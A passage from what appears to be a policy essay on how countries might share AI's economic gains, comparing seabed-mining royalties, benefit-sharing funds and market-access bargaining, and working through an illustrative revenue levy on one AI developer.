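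Cheap electricity and land attract data centres. Before construction, governments compete for the investment and may offer tax breaks. Once a data centre is built, its owner cannot move it, so the government has more bargaining power. The government could misuse that power only once, though, because other investors would notice. A safer approach is to use the original permit to reserve some computing capacity for local users.

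Drug research may also give countries leverage. Tomašev and colleagues argue that as AI makes scientific ideas easier to generate, physical testing becomes the bottleneck, and clinical trials cannot proceed without volunteers. A country that hosts a trial could require affordable access to the drug if it works. But the country would need to protect volunteers from pressure, and companies could move many trials elsewhere.

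Control over market access is probably a country's strongest source of bargaining power, since a company needs access for as long as it wants to sell there. Wiaterek and Snoeij observed in 2025 that India was OpenAI's second-largest market and suggested that it could demand better terms. A small country could not do this alone, but a regional bloc might. Blocking an AI service would also hurt the businesses and schools that use it, so the threat works best where users have another supplier. Competition among AI companies therefore gives poorer countries some of the bargaining power that Indonesia had when it controlled samples of a changing virus.

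### A levy on one company's revenue

AI also differs from seabed mining in that it already has paying customers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the three months to 30 September. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion. The table applies the Cali Fund's suggested rates and the low starting royalty under discussion for the seabed.

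| Charge | Base over a year | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent of revenue | $68 billion | $68 million |
| 1 percent of operating profit | None, because of the loss | Nothing |
| 1 percent of adjusted operating profit | $10.2 billion | $102 million |
| 2.5 percent of revenue | $68 billion | $1.7 billion |

The adjusted figure uses the company's 15 percent operating margin, which excludes the cost of share-based pay and of matching employees' charitable donations. The company could therefore owe $102 million or nothing, depending on how profit is defined. The amount also depends on when profit is measured, since the company had an operating profit of $974 million one quarter earlier. Seabed negotiators preferred a royalty partly to avoid such problems.

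Even the smallest positive payment in the table, $68 million, is more than governments have reported receiving under the Nagoya Protocol since 2014. The royalty would raise over half of the UN fund's $3 billion target each year. If 168 states, roughly the membership of the seabed Authority, divided the royalty equally, each would receive about $10 million, or about $840 per resident in Nauru and less than one cent per resident in India. Under the Authority's preferred formula, India would get about $123 million, or nearly nine cents per person.

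The royalty would also be a heavier burden than its 2.5 percent rate makes it seem. In the third quarter, it would have cost Anthropic $425 million and increased its operating loss to $992 million. Anthropic could have paid, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, but it would have had to spend less on research or raise prices, including for customers in the countries the royalty was meant to help. Competition may limit price rises, since price cuts and discounts had already reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

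This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Revenue had grown 47 percent in one quarter, so four times the third-quarter figure could be far from the company's actual revenue over the next year. The calculation covers one developer, ignores any taxes it already pays, and assumes it would not change its behaviour to avoid the charge. It also leaves open which government would collect the money. A country that imposed the levy alone might have to limit it to sales within its borders, and its voters might want to keep the proceeds.

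A larger omission is the money the developer passes on to other companies. Anthropic blamed its loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, so some of the gains from its sales went to suppliers, much as part of a seabed contractor's profit would go to subcontractors. Taxing suppliers as well would reach more of the gains but could tax the same sale twice, unless each company could deduct the tax its suppliers had paid.

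A levy on AI sales would miss some gains. A bank that runs a free model on its own servers pays nothing to a developer, however much it saves on staff. Ordinary taxes on the bank's profits may be the only practical way to collect a share of those savings.

### Which parts of each model carry over

The older regimes combined several elements, but a designer can adopt them separately. For example, a payment rule may suit AI even if the legal claim behind it does not.

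| Design decision | Carries over | Does not carry over | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | National power to tax and regulate, as with rooibos | Common ownership of the seabed | Companies already own their models |
| Bringing in the leaders | The 1994 Agreement's condition that key states join first | The 1982 plan for compulsory sales of technology | Leading states can stay out, and transfers may spread dangerous capabilities |
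| What to charge | A percentage of revenue | A charge on profit alone | Profit varies with accounting choices and heavy investment |
| Dividing the money | A formula based on population and income | The Cali Fund's biodiversity index | Biodiversity says nothing about a country's need for AI |
| General promises | Free release of suitable models, like satellite images | Reliance on the promise for income | Free copies create access but no duty to pay |
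| Separate contracts | Licences for new, private data | A Nagoya contract for every source of training data | One model draws on too many sources |
| Detecting use | Checks on sales and large computing facilities | Tracing a model's output to a particular document | Accounts and data centres are easier to inspect |
| Common fund | Compulsory payments, as under the high-seas agreement | The Cali Fund's voluntary payments | Companies gain by letting competitors pay |
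| Delivering goods | Advance contracts for a share of current output | COVAX's reliance on late donations | Computing is most valuable during a shortage |

An AI scheme that took effect once enough countries had joined, as the 1994 Agreement did, could attract 60 countries and still cover very little of the industry, because about 90 percent of computing capacity is in the United States and China. Its founders could require both to join before it took effect, but that would give each a veto. They could instead start without them and charge companies for access to members' markets, as long as those markets were large enough for companies to care about.

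Detecting who owes payment should be easier for AI than for plants or gene sequences, provided the charge does not depend on where the training data came from. Tax authorities already audit sales, and large data centres are hard to hide. But developers have become more secretive about their data, so a country trying to prove that a model was trained on its songs or medical texts would face much the same difficulty as a provider looking for its plant in a foreign laboratory.
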